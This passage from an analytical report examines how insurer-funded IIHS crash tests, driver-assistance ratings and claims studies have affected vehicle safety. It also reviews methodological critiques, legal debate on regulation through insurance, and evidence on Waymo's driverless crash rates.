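That last adjustment has a weakness. The researchers separated belted and unbelted people because those in vehicles with worse ratings were less likely to wear belts. But the published formula divides deaths in each category by all registered vehicles, regardless of belt use. Suppose two groups of cars protect people equally well, but 10% of people in the first group and 20% in the second don't wear belts. The second group will have twice as many unbelted deaths per registered car, so the first group's design will seem 50% effective for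 unbelted people even though it made no difference. For belted people, the error is smaller and in the opposite direction, with the first group having 12.5% more deaths per registered car.

This could matter a good deal, because unbelted people account for 56% of the lives counted as saved. Some of them probably were saved. Haddon argued in the 1960s that better design would protect people who ignored safety advice.

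### From lives to dollars

Schumacher and colleagues valued these lives in dollars using the Transportation Department's value of a statistical life, which is the amount society would be willing to pay for safety improvements that prevent one death. That figure rose from $2.7 million in 1999 to $13.7 million in 2024. Multiplying the lives saved each year by that year's figure and adding up the results gives $538 billion, or about $11 million per life.

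The $538 billion is 897 times the $600 million that insurers gave IIHS and HLDI over the same period. Following government guidance, the researchers also tried values of life 40% lower and 40% higher, which gave ratios of 538 and 1,255. That range reflects uncertainty about the value of a life, but not about the number of lives saved.

The official value of a life also rose from $3.0 million in 2006 to $5.8 million in 2007, so a life saved in 2007 counts for almost twice as much as one saved a year earlier. The total leaves out medical, legal and insurance costs, and including them would make the benefit larger.

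A bigger problem is that the $600 million includes only what insurers paid. Carmakers also had to pay for stronger structures and extra airbags, and their customers presumably covered much of that cost. If the improvements added $200 to the cost of each new vehicle, at 15 million vehicles a year for 25 years, the total would be $75 billion and the ratio would fall from 897 to about 7. That would still be an excellent return, but the difference matters to anyone deciding whether to copy the programme for another industry.

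### If IIHS had never run the tests

The three researchers work for IIHS, the organisation they were assessing. When IIHS announced the results, it quoted one of them, chief operating officer Joseph Nolan, thanking member companies for their "unwavering support". This is a reason to check the study carefully, though they made that easier by publishing their formula and how each main choice affected the result.

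The most generous assumption was that, without the tests, the share of good vehicles would have stayed at its starting level for up to 25 years. In the side-crash example, the share rose from 10% to 80%, and the formula credited the test with saving 583 lives. If regulation, lawsuits and competition would have raised the share to 60% anyway, the same formula gives only 167.

Car safety would probably have improved somewhat without IIHS. The rate of car deaths in the United States fell by an average of 3% a year from 1920 to 2010, according to *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026), and most of that period came before the first IIHS crash rating. The rate has not fallen since 2010, even though the share of good vehicles kept growing. Worse driving may have hidden the benefit of better cars, but the national figures on their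 own don't show a large effect from the tests.

NHTSA was more cautious about crediting testing. In a 2024 report that Schumacher and colleagues cite, the agency estimated that half a century of vehicle safety improvements saved 40,348 lives in 2019, about half of them through seat belts. It credited some lives to the first few years of its own crash-test ratings, but none to its later ratings or to IIHS, because it had already counted the improvements from those later years under particular technologies and regulations and didn't want to count them twice.

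Schumacher and colleagues reply that the timing favours IIHS. Carmakers usually make most of their improvements in the first years of a test, and the government's frontal ratings began in 1978, long before those of IIHS. The government added a side test for the 1997 model year, six years before IIHS did. When the government added a second side test, using a pole, for the 2012 model year, about 90% of the vehicles IIHS had rated already had a good rating in the IIHS side test. IIHS also measures intrusion into the cabin, which the government's ratings don't cover.

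This is a fairly strong argument against crediting government ratings. It is a weaker argument against crediting lawsuits and competition between carmakers, because both were present throughout and have no start date to compare.

The paper is inconsistent about how strong a roof the government required. It describes the updated federal standard in one place as similar to what IIHS required for a good rating, and in another as only enough for a low marginal rating. If the second description is correct, IIHS deserves more of the credit for strong roofs, but only 1,432 lives are in question, so the total hardly changes.

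Some omissions make the estimate too low. It leaves out people whose belt use was unknown and vehicles IIHS hadn't rated, though carmakers may have improved those vehicles too. It also excludes headlights, automatic braking and the updated front and side tests. The study included newer vehicles only if they had side airbags and stability control, so the estimate omits any benefit from IIHS helping to make that equipment common.

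### Different cars, different drivers

Some of the difference between good vehicles and the rest may be due to who drives them. Schumacher and colleagues didn't adjust for drivers' age or sex, or for the weight of the vehicle. Instead, they compared their results with five earlier studies that had made such adjustments.

The results for side crashes were similar. Teoh and Lund found in 2011 that drivers of good vehicles were 70% less likely to die in a side crash than drivers of poor ones. The results matched less closely for the driver-side small overlap test. Teoh and Monfort found in 2023 that drivers of good vehicles were 12% less likely to die than drivers of poor ones, but the difference in the new study was 20 to 25%. It should if anything have been smaller, because the new study compared good vehicles with a group that included acceptable and marginal ones.

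These comparisons are not an independent check, because Teoh, who co-wrote the 2026 study, also worked on four of the five earlier ones. Liu and colleagues list the 2011 side-crash study among those that assume safer drivers don't choose safer cars. The earliest of the five, by Farmer, looked at pairs of vehicles that had hit each other, so that both had been through the same collision. Liu and colleagues found evidence that differences between drivers still distort this method. It also can't cover single-vehicle crashes, which made up 55% of fatal crashes in 2017.

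A small difference between drivers could have a noticeable effect. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that drunk drivers are 13 times as likely as others to be in a fatal crash. Suppose 1% of the people driving good cars are drunk, compared with 2% of those driving other cars. Even if the cars were identical, the first group would have about 10% fewer fatal crashes. That is half the effect Schumacher and colleagues found for belted people in the moderate overlap test.

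### An independent estimate

The best independent study, Sheehan-Connor's *Reducing informational asymmetry impacts choices and improves safety* (2022), found that the IIHS tests prevent at least 1,650 deaths a year, a benefit worth $3,000 per vehicle. It also found that carmakers responded to the tests by building safer vehicles and that people bought more of the highly rated ones.

The study uses the year a carmaker redesigned each model. An earlier version, *Do Vehicle Crash Tests Save Lives?* (2014), explains how this works for head-on collisions. It covers American crashes from 1991 to 2011 in which at least one driver died. In many of them the other driver survived, which makes it possible to estimate how each car affected its driver's chances of surviving. The estimates also account for the drivers' ages, seat belts, airbags, drink-driving, and the weight, class and make of each vehicle.

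Carmakers knew in advance that the tests would start in 1995, and they redesigned an unusually large number of models that year. Some may have hurried a redesign because they expected the car to do well. To avoid this problem, the study predicts the year of each redesign from the model's usual schedule. If a carmaker normally redesigned a car every five years and had last done so in 1991, the predicted year is 1996, even if the carmaker released the new version early, in 1995.

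For cars redesigned before 1995, newer designs were no better than older ones at keeping drivers alive in head-on collisions. After 1995, each year's redesigns tended to be safer than the last. IIHS test scores followed the same pattern. These trends are the best support for Schumacher and colleagues' assumption that cars wouldn't have improved much without the tests, at least for frontal crashes and in the first years. But Liu and colleagues note that the published form of the government's ratings also dates from the 1990s, so IIHS may not be responsible for all of the improvement.

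The trend accounted for a 10% fall in driver deaths in head-on collisions between 1991 and 2011, about a fifth of the actual fall. The earlier version valued this at more than $500 per vehicle, about a sixth of the later $3,000. Such a large change suggests the result depends heavily on the method or on which crashes the study counts.

The IIHS estimate averages about 1,860 lives a year. That is close to Sheehan-Connor's 1,650, but his figure is a lower bound and the two studies use very different methods, so the agreement may be partly luck.

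Maheshri and Winston think most research of this kind can't show what caused a fall in deaths. Crash tests leave out how people drive, and studies based on police reports leave out everyone who avoided a crash. These gaps matter because drivers may take more risks in a car that feels safer. Suppose 100,000 cars have 100 serious crashes a year and 10 deaths. A new design halves the chance of dying in a crash, but its drivers feel safer and crash 20% more often. There are now 120 crashes and 6 deaths. A researcher who looks only at crashes will conclude that the design cut deaths by half, but it cut them by 40%.

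The 2014 version of Sheehan-Connor's study has this limitation because it includes only crashes that killed someone. Schumacher and colleagues avoid it by counting deaths per registered vehicle, which would reflect any extra crashes, but they adjust much less for who the drivers were.

It isn't clear that stronger cars have made people drive much worse. Maheshri and Winston cite their own earlier finding that riskier driving seemed to cancel out the benefit of early airbags and antilock brakes, but Liu and colleagues describe the wider evidence as inconsistent. Drivers can feel antilock brakes working but not a reinforced door pillar, though they may have read about the car's rating.

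The IIHS estimate also counts only people inside the rated vehicles, so it would miss any harm to others. A rating that rewarded heavy vehicles could be especially harmful, because extra weight protects the people inside at the expense of everyone they hit. IIHS avoids this by rating cars as if both vehicles in a crash weighed the same. *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?* (Duong and Scott, 2025) estimates that taking weight into account in ratings would make a representative new vehicle permanently 7% heavier.

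The tests very probably saved thousands of lives, and could well have saved tens of thousands. The method isn't precise enough to support a figure as exact as 48,352. Even if IIHS deserved only a tenth of the credit, the tests would still have saved about 4,800 people, and the benefit would be around 90 times what insurers paid.

### The dispute over regulation by insurance

Crash testing is only one thing insurers do, and legal scholars disagree about whether insurance usually makes people safer. Ben-Shahar and Logue's 2012 article *Outsourcing Regulation*, the best-known case that it can, argues that insurers can sometimes regulate behaviour better than the government because they have better information and stronger reasons to use it. An insurer collects data on thousands of claims and loses money if it misjudges them. A regulator inspects only a small sample of an industry's activity,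 and its staff don't earn more when accidents fall, while a court sees only the evidence the two sides bring.

Insurance also leaves people more choice than a safety rule, which requires the same precaution from everyone, even where it costs more than it is worth. An insurer can offer a discount for the precaution and let each customer decide. Insurers can also encourage precautions that mostly benefit other people. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, Ben-Shahar and Logue give the example of hidden tracking devices that help recover stolen cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, so each device also protects other owners. Insurers often gave 20% discounts for installing one.

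Their best evidence that premiums reduce harm is research suggesting that workplaces, especially at larger firms, became safer when insurers based each employer's premium on its own injury record. Their argument about cars is more theoretical. They expect liability premiums to discourage people from buying heavy vehicles that injure others, but in HLDI's figures a very large pickup's lower collision costs nearly offset its higher injury costs. They don't claim that insurers are always better than the government, and they acknowledge that an insurer's interests can differ from society's.

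Baker and Swedloff divide what liability insurers do into seven activities. The table shows how each applies to car insurance.

| Activity | What car insurers do |
|---|---|
| Risk-based pricing | Set premiums by type of car, accident record and mileage |
| Underwriting, or deciding whom to insure and at what price | Collect data on drivers, but give them little safety advice |
| Contract design | Use deductibles for damage to the driver's own car and exclude deliberate harm |
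| Claims management | Choose the lawyers and decide when to settle |
| Loss prevention services | Give general advice, such as to wear a seat belt |
| Research and education | Pay for safety research and driver education |
| Engagement with public regulation | Lobby for safety rules at every level of government |

The first five activities affect the policyholder. Car insurers have done the most in the last two, which are the only ones that can easily influence a carmaker.

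An insurer's advice should be worth having because the insurer has to pay the claim whether its advice was good or bad. An accountant or lawyer whose advice turns out badly usually pays only if somebody proves negligence, and so has less reason to get it right.

But policyholders don't always want the advice. Baker and Swedloff describe how two officials at an insurer that covered company directors prepared detailed recommendations for a customer on avoiding lawsuits. The customer sent them back because it didn't want them in its files. Executives may prefer an insurer that pays for lawsuits and otherwise leaves them alone, and the shareholders pay the premium.

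Insurers also have little reason to prevent harm they don't cover. Home insurance in the United States excludes deliberate injuries, so insurers pay for very little gun violence. Baker and Swedloff found that insurers did almost nothing to reduce it. The same could happen wherever insurers exclude a dangerous product from coverage.

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz have a more basic objection. They accept that insurers use deductibles, premiums and exclusions to make customers more careful, but they think these tools mostly limit the extra carelessness that insurance itself encourages. That doesn't necessarily make people safer than they would be without insurance.

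Suppose 1,000 uninsured drivers would cause 50 injuries a year. With full insurance they drive a little less carefully, and injuries rise to 54. Their insurer adds a deductible, and injuries fall to 51. The insurer could truthfully report that its deductible prevented 3 injuries, but there is still one more injury than there would be without insurance.

Trout's idea of a net regulatory effect uses the right comparison. Insurance has that effect only if it brings injuries below 50.

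Crash testing largely escapes Abraham and Schwarcz's objection. If safer cars cut injuries by a fifth, the insured drivers would cause about 41 injuries, well below 50. That improvement comes from the cars, not from undoing carelessness, so it also protects people who never bought insurance. The lives-saved studies don't measure how much more carelessly people drive because they have insurance, but that effect is probably modest in car liability insurance.

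### Trout's conditions

Trout divides the question into two steps. There must first be something for insurers to correct, meaning that people are taking too little care for some reason other than insurance. He lists several possible reasons:

- A company or person may have too little money to pay for the harm they cause. Lawyers call this being judgment-proof.
- Competition may push companies to neglect safety, or to leave research to their rivals.
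- Buyers may know less about a product's dangers than the seller.
- Everyone might gain from a precaution that nobody has enough reason to pay for alone.
- A company close to failure may gamble on survival, and one that expects a government rescue may worry too little about disaster.
- People may be overconfident.

The second step is to ask whether insurers will correct the problem. According to Trout, this depends on the type of policyholder, risk and insurer, and on the structure of the insurance market. For example, an insurer that covers a predictable risk and sees many claims can learn from them which precautions work. An insurer that has to compete for customers may underprice the risk.

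Ordinary drivers meet the first condition. Baker and Swedloff point out that most drivers would have too little money to be worth suing if they had no insurance. If Ana had no savings and no policy, the threat of a lawsuit from Ben would hardly affect how she drove. Insurance replaces that weak threat with a premium that rises after a crash. Even insured drivers almost never pay an injured person out of their own pocket, so the premium provides most of the deterrence that liability is supposed to provide.

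Trout finds that insurance generally has less potential to reduce accidents caused by products, because customers can already punish a company that sells dangerous ones. He thinks insurance can add more when the harm falls on people who aren't customers and when it could be catastrophic. Most car crashes are small, and a car's design mainly protects its own driver and passengers, so crashworthiness looks like a poor candidate for improvement through insurance.

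The crash tests worked anyway because one of Trout's other conditions held. Customers can avoid a dangerous product only if they know it is dangerous, and they can't tell how a car will crumple by looking at it in a showroom. Sheehan-Connor treats this lack of information as the main problem the tests addressed. Once buyers could see the ratings, competition between carmakers could produce much of the improvement in safety.

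### Information instead of control

IIHS has no power over carmakers and depends on buyers, journalists and sometimes the government to act on what it publishes. Drivers' insurers paid for IIHS, so its success doesn't fit well with Ben-Shahar and Logue's own theory. They argue that a manufacturer's liability insurer is much better placed to make products safer than users' insurers are, because it can examine designs, factories and warnings, while a health insurer usually doesn't know which products its customers own.

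Car insurance is an exception to that reasoning because a car insurer knows which model each customer drives. It can therefore connect claims to designs, which a health insurer can't do with ladders or lawnmowers. This helped car insurers see which models were costly to insure.

Ben-Shahar and Logue also suggest that the government could largely leave car safety ratings to insurers. They say the industry has published well-known ratings for more than 50 years, starting long before the government did, but the first IIHS crash-test ratings came about 17 years after the government's programme began. IIHS was adding to an existing public programme, so its success is not evidence that insurers could have replaced one.

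## Driver assistance: what insurers' ratings and claims data have changed

Crash tests cover only what happens once a crash is unavoidable. Since about 2011, insurers have also studied software that takes over part of the driving, mainly automatic emergency braking and partial automation. Automatic braking acts only when a crash looks likely, while partial automation steers and controls speed continuously and requires the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over. Automatic braking might have prevented Ana's crash, but partial automation might have tempted her to pick up her phone.

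Insurers can measure whether a driver-assistance product works, give regulators evidence or a standard to use, or lead a carmaker to change the design. They have done all three for automatic braking. They have also measured a good deal about partial automation, but it is much less clear that they have changed anything there.

### Automatic braking in claims and crash records

HLDI first reported lower claims for City Safety, Volvo's low-speed braking system, in 2011. By 2015 it had studied nine systems from five carmakers, and some of the systems only warned the driver, according to IIHS's *Stopping power* (2015). Volvos with City Safety had 15 to 29% fewer claims, depending on the type of cover. Subarus with EyeSight had 15% fewer claims for damage to other people's property and 35% fewer for injuries to people outside the car.

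Across these systems, injury claims against the driver fell about twice as much as property claims. Many of those injuries are whiplash from rear-end crashes, which the systems are designed to prevent.

Some systems looked less beneficial under collision cover. The average collision claim for Honda Accords with radar-based crash warning was $522 higher, probably because the radar sits in the front grille and is expensive to repair. But those Accords had 39% fewer injury claims from other people. An insurer that looked only at collision cover could have concluded that the system wasn't worth having.

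The effect is larger in police-reported crashes. Cars with automatic braking had 50% fewer rear-end crashes and 56% fewer with injuries, according to IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016). Warnings without automatic braking were associated with reductions of 27% and 20%.

Claims for damage to other people's property fell by only 13%, according to IIHS's *Autobrake is good, but it could be better*. This is compatible with a much larger fall in rear-end crashes, because insurers also pay for many car park scrapes and other crashes that automatic braking doesn't address. For example, if rear-end crashes caused 26 of every 100 property claims and automatic braking prevented half of them, claims would fall by 13%.

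A study of Australia and five European countries also found that cars with low-speed automatic braking had 38% fewer rear-end injury crashes than similar cars without it. The researchers compared how often cars hit another vehicle from behind with how often they were hit from behind. This method could exaggerate the benefit if automatic braking makes cars more likely to be hit from behind, but HLDI found no measurable increase in such crashes in repair claims for two Volvo models.

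Most of the cars in the foreign study were also Volvos, whose buyers may be unusual. But results were similar for several carmakers, so differences between buyers are unlikely to explain the whole benefit.

### Whether ratings sped up automatic braking

IIHS began rating these systems in September 2013, partly to encourage carmakers to adopt them faster. Engineers drove each car at 12 and 25 miles per hour toward an inflatable target shaped like the back of a car. A car could earn up to five points for slowing down and one for a warning that met federal criteria. One point earned a basic rating, two to four an advanced rating, and five or six a superior rating.

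Of the first 74 vehicles, 7 were rated superior, 6 advanced and 25 basic, according to IIHS (2013). The other 36 had no system that qualified. Toyota's Prius v supposedly had automatic braking but hardly slowed down in the test.

Several carmakers soon improved their systems. Toyota changed the systems on the Highlander and Prius to earn advanced ratings, according to Claims Journal's *Front Crash Prevention Systems in Autos Key to Preventing Crashes* (2014). ITS International quoted David Zuby, then IIHS's chief research officer, as saying that BMW and Lexus had added more braking and received higher ratings. The Mazda 6 went from advanced to superior for 2016, and the Volkswagen Golf from basic to advanced.

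IIHS says some carmakers made these upgrades to earn higher ratings. IIHS is describing its own influence, and some of the changes might have happened anyway. Still, because so many improvements came within two or three years, the ratings probably affected how well the systems braked.

It is harder to tell whether the ratings also led carmakers to put automatic braking in more cars. By the 2015 model year, 27% of models offered it, more than twice the share in 2012. But the technology was already spreading before the first ratings, and Volvo had made it standard on one model in 2008.

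IIHS strengthened the incentive by requiring at least a basic rating for its 2014 Top Safety Pick+ award and an advanced rating for the 2015 award. By the end of 2022, every vehicle it tested earned a superior rating, so it dropped the test. Over the same period, European testers had begun rating automatic braking, NHTSA had announced plans to recommend it to buyers, and 20 carmakers had promised to make it standard. No available comparison separates the effect of the IIHS ratings from these other pressures.

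The carmakers' promise does show that the insurer-funded test influenced more than buyers, because the test supplied the standard for an agreement backed by the regulator. The braking that carmakers agreed to provide matched an advanced rating in the original IIHS test, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

### A harder braking test

In 2024, IIHS introduced a tougher braking test, which runs at 31, 37 and 43 miles per hour and adds a motorcycle and the back of a lorry trailer as targets. Of the first 10 vehicles tested, 3 earned a good or acceptable rating, but 22 of the next 30 did, according to IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025).

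That comparison exaggerates the improvement. The first ten vehicles were all small SUVs, while the next thirty included BMWs, a Lexus and other luxury models that may have had better systems all along. Progress looks slower across whole model years. According to IIHS (2026), more than 70% of the 2025 models it tested earned a good or acceptable rating, compared with more than 77% of the 2026 models tested by March.

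In October 2026, IIHS published its first braking ratings for cargo vans and heavy-duty pickups, using the same tests as for passenger vehicles. Marginal and poor ratings were common (IIHS, 2026). This is consistent with carmakers concentrating on the vehicles that IIHS already rated. But commercial vehicles are also heavier, and many federal safety standards for passenger cars don't apply to them, so the lack of earlier ratings may explain only part of the gap with passenger vehicles.

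In November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying the federal braking rule by two years, to September 2031 for major carmakers. Its administrator said in the agency's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, "The technology has not progressed as much as expected." IIHS had called carmakers' progress impressive the year before.

IIHS and NHTSA were judging cars against different standards. The federal rule covers speeds of up to 62 miles per hour. IIHS's vehicle test stops at 43, and in the 2025 round every car rated acceptable still hit the motorcycle at that speed. A high pass rate in the insurers' test therefore did little to show that carmakers were ready for the federal rule. NHTSA based its proposal on preliminary results from its own tests.

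### Looking for a benefit from partial automation

More than half of new model lines in the United States offered partial automation in 2023. These systems could plausibly prevent crashes. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, is associated with less tailgating, and lane centring could stop a car from drifting off the road.

HLDI began looking for an effect of partial automation on insurance losses in *Impact of Nissan ProPILOT Assist on insurance losses* (2019). Its 2021 studies covered Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019, and BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017. Rogues with automatic braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, but adding ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation system, brought no further reduction. According to IIHS (2024), BMW's system likewise added no measurable benefit to the 25% reduction among cars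 with automatic braking and adaptive cruise control.

Claims records couldn't establish whether partial automation makes driving safer, because they don't show which road a crash happened on. Partial automation is mainly for freeways, so thousands of minor low-speed collisions elsewhere could obscure any benefit there.

*Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) examined police-reported crashes of the same vehicles in 17 states from 2013 to 2022. Cicchino, who heads research at IIHS, looked only at rear-end crashes and unintended lane departures, which partial automation might prevent. She estimated mileage from odometer readings and adjusted for driver age and sex, state, and model year.

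The table compares Rogues that had ProPILOT with Rogues that had only the relevant emergency features, such as automatic braking. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Type of crash | Freeways and similar roads | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 26% fewer (0 to 45%) | 43% fewer (20 to 59%) |
| Lane departure | 25% fewer (0 to 44%) | 31% fewer (7 to 49%) |

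Other differences in the cars or their drivers probably explain much of ProPILOT's apparent benefit in the freeway column, because the gap was at least as large on slow local roads. If the system had caused the gap, it should have been smaller there, since drivers seldom use partial automation on those roads and ProPILOT's lane centring works below 37 miles per hour only behind another vehicle.

Better headlights are one possible explanation. Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have them, and the difference in freeway lane departures was greatest in the dark. People who paid extra for ProPILOT may also have driven differently.

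Cicchino acknowledges a weakness in the check on slow roads. She knew drivers' total mileage but not how much of it was on each type of road. Suppose two groups of equally safe drivers each cover 10,000 miles a year, all on local roads and freeways. Drivers with ProPILOT cover 4,000 miles on local roads, and the others cover 5,000. Even if the system does nothing, the ProPILOT group will have 20% fewer local crashes per total mile. It will also have 20% more freeway crashes, which could hide a real benefit there.

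The BMW results were inconclusive. Cars with partial automation had 11% fewer lane-departure crashes on freeways than cars with only lane departure prevention, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 32% fewer to 17% more. Cicchino couldn't fairly compare rear-end crashes because BMWs with partial automation also had better automatic braking.

Even if partial automation prevented crashes, the effect would be hard to detect in data like these. Cicchino didn't know whether the system was on when a car crashed, and many owners rarely use it. In a study she cites of GM's Super Cruise, the system was never used in 28% of the vehicles that had it. There are also few crashes for partial automation to prevent, since rear-end crashes and unintended lane departures on interstate highways made up only 6% of police-reported crashes in 2021. If drivers used it for half their interstate miles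 and it prevented a third of these crashes on those miles, total police-reported crashes would fall by about 1%.

The studies give carmakers little support for advertising partial automation as a safety feature. Tesla has done so, but Cicchino cites research by Goodall in which the gap between Tesla's crash rates with and without its Autopilot system narrowed after he accounted for how much of the driving was on freeways. The studies also don't show that partial automation is useless or dangerous. They covered early systems, and newer ones may be better.

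### Testing whether a car keeps its driver alert

IIHS had meanwhile turned to the question of whether partial automation keeps drivers paying attention. Drivers find it harder to stay attentive as a system becomes more reliable, because they have less to do. In one fatal crash, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot drove into a highway divider while its driver was playing a game on his phone.

In March 2020, IIHS's *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* set out design guidelines for driver assistance systems. They recommended that cars monitor drivers in more than one way and give increasingly urgent warnings when attention wanders. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car should slow to a stop and lock the driver out of the system for the rest of the trip. Under the guidelines, the system also shouldn't change lanes without the driver's input, or switch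 off lane centring whenever the driver adjusts the wheel.

Some of this advice rests on surveys as well as observed driving. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey of 1,260 owners about their habits. Those whose cars allowed shared steering were 40 to 48% less likely to say they would stay hands-free in traffic or on roads that would worry most people. The cars came from different brands, so their owners may have differed in other ways.

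IIHS expected to publish ratings of safeguards for partial driving automation in 2022, but did not release the first ones until March 2024. IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024) describes how testers try to fool a system. They cover its camera with foil, drape cheesecloth over the driver's face, and have the driver look down or hold a phone-sized foam block. If the car senses hands through the steering wheel, they also attach an ankle weight to the wheel. They run almost every test three times.

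IIHS tested 14 systems from nine brands. The table gives the main requirements in each category and the number of systems that earned a good or poor rating.

| Category | Main requirements | Good | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Notice if the driver looks away or has busy hands | 0 | 8 |
| Attention reminders | Give two types of alert within 10 seconds, then a third type or a slowdown before 20 | 4 | 7 |
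| Emergency response | Slow down within 35 seconds, call for help and lock the driver out | 1 | 3 |
| Lane changes | Let the driver start or confirm each one | 12 | 2 |
| Restarting after a stop | Restart only after a short stop and if the driver is watching | 7 | 3 |
| Shared steering | Stay on when the driver adjusts the wheel | 11 | 3 |
| Safety features | Work only with seat belts fastened and emergency systems on | 3 | 8 |

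Only Teammate, on the Lexus LS, earned an overall rating of acceptable. When its driver looked away while holding a foam block, it gave audible and visual alerts after 4 seconds and began an emergency slowdown after 16. GM's Super Cruise and one of Nissan's two systems were rated marginal, and the other 11 were rated poor, according to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024).

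The overall ratings depend a good deal on how IIHS weighted the categories. One of Ford's systems was rated poor overall with only one poor category, while Super Cruise was rated marginal with three. The ratings also don't cover how well a system drives, as Mercedes pointed out in its response. Ratings launched in 2020 by the European New Car Assessment Programme, a car-testing body, covered both the safeguards and the control of speed and steering, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020).

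### What the safeguard ratings have changed

In its March 2020 guidelines, IIHS recommended against automatic lane changes, which Cadillac, a GM brand, was planning for 2021. GM added them anyway, and in 2024 Super Cruise earned a poor rating for changing lanes without any input from the driver. IIHS also criticised Tesla's Autopilot in 2020 for switching off lane centring when the driver steered, and the 2023 software it tested still did so.

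After the 2024 ratings, Nissan said it was evaluating the results, Mercedes said it took them seriously, and BMW said it would consider them as its systems evolved, according to CleanTechnica's *IIHS Gives Poor Rating To Automated Driving Systems From Tesla* (2024). GM replied that Super Cruise was meant to improve the driving experience, not to be a safety feature. None of these statements promised a specific change.

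IIHS expected rapid improvement, since some fixes might need only a software update. It said some carmakers were already updating their systems, and the Tesla version it tested predated the company's December 2023 recall. But those changes were under way before the ratings came out, so they are weak evidence that the ratings influenced carmakers. It is unclear whether any carmaker has since changed a system because of its rating.

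In January 2026, IIHS's ratings page still listed only the original 14 systems, so a carmaker that had fixed its system would have had no better rating to advertise. IIHS also didn't require the safeguards for its 2026 awards, which have been one of its main ways of influencing carmakers. IIHS has said the first technology against risky driving to join the Top Safety Pick+ criteria will be one that helps drivers keep to the speed limit.

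There is little sign that regulators have based a standard on the safeguard ratings either. When IIHS published the ratings, its president, David Harkey, said NHTSA needed to do more to set standards for partial automation (Fortune, 2024).

Buyers may be another obstacle. Drivers who pay for automatic braking presumably want it to work well, so a better rating helps to sell the car. But some people who pay for partial automation may want to relax, and a good safeguard rating could lead them to choose a different car because stricter safeguards make relaxing harder. Many Autopilot users learned how long they could ignore its reminders before the warnings escalated, and some used this to keep doing other things, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*.

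## Driverless vehicles: who measures, prices and recovers

No human is expected to supervise a driverless vehicle or take over during the trip. If one runs into the back of Ben's car at a light, there is no driver like Ana to blame and no driving record to base a premium on. The company running the vehicle is responsible for the driving, and it may have developed the software too. If it did, an insurer that covers the company has a contract with the designer, which drivers' insurers never had with carmakers. That ought to give insurers more influence than they had over ordinary cars, provided the company buys insurance from them.

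Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project and opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

### Eleven claims in 25 million miles

Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, has studied liability claims against Waymo twice. The first study covered 3.8 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix. There were no injury claims, according to Waymo (2023). Human drivers would probably have had about four, judging by the rates in the second study.

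The second study covered 25.3 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. It compared Waymo's claims with a baseline for human drivers that Swiss Re built from more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles. Waymo (2024) reports 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when Swiss Re compared Waymo only with newer cars that had driver assistance (Jang, 2026, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*).

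Those percentages are based on nine property damage claims and two injury claims, compared with roughly 75 and 25 expected for human drivers. Even if Swiss Re's baseline is exactly right, chance could have changed such small counts a good deal. A simple calculation gives 95% confidence intervals of about 77 to 95% for the reduction in property damage claims and 71 to 99% for injury claims. Even at the bottom of both ranges, Waymo would have far fewer claims than human drivers.

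The study has other limits. It uses liability claims as a stand-in for crashes that were Waymo's fault, so it leaves out crashes that someone else caused but a better driver might have avoided. Some injury claims arrive long after the crash. Outside researchers can't easily repeat the work without Waymo's claims records.

### IIHS counts the crashes

In July 2026 IIHS published a study that required Waymo's mileage but not those records. Companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA, and until 2025 they had to include minor scrapes that ordinary drivers wouldn't report. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes on public roads, which left 736 crashes. They then used each crash's description to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. For example, they counted a crash if an airbag deployed, but not if someone complained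 of pain and then left the scene.

Only 22% of the crashes passed, including 64 that involved Waymo vehicles with no human driver. Over about 50 million miles, that was 68% fewer than human drivers had in the same cities, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). People would have had about 200 such crashes, so luck can't explain the difference. The difference varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though Waymo had driven much less there.

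*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo vehicles rear-ended others 91% less often than human-driven vehicles did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. This probably explains why Swiss Re found a larger benefit than IIHS. Liability claims mostly reflect crashes that Waymo caused, while IIHS also counted those in which a human driver ran into a Waymo.

The IIHS comparison could be wrong in either direction. People fail to report about half of all crashes to the police, so the human rate is probably too low and Waymo's advantage too small. But the companies write the crash descriptions, so the error could also favor Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to apply a similar reasonable-person test to the same kind of federal reports. In 18% of the crashes where an airbag had deployed, the model judged the crash too minor to report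 because the description never mentioned the airbag. A researcher who relied on descriptions alone would miss some serious crashes.

IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes, but part of that reduction comes from cars with nobody in them. About half of the driverless vehicles in Jang's data were empty when they crashed. Among the more serious crashes, 66% of those involving human drivers injured someone, compared with 28% of the driverless ones. Counting only driverless vehicles with passengers raises the second figure to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Applying the same correction to IIHS's result would change the reduction from 81% to roughly 70%. That seems the fairer number, because empty taxis aren't transporting anyone, but it is only a rough check because the two samples differ.

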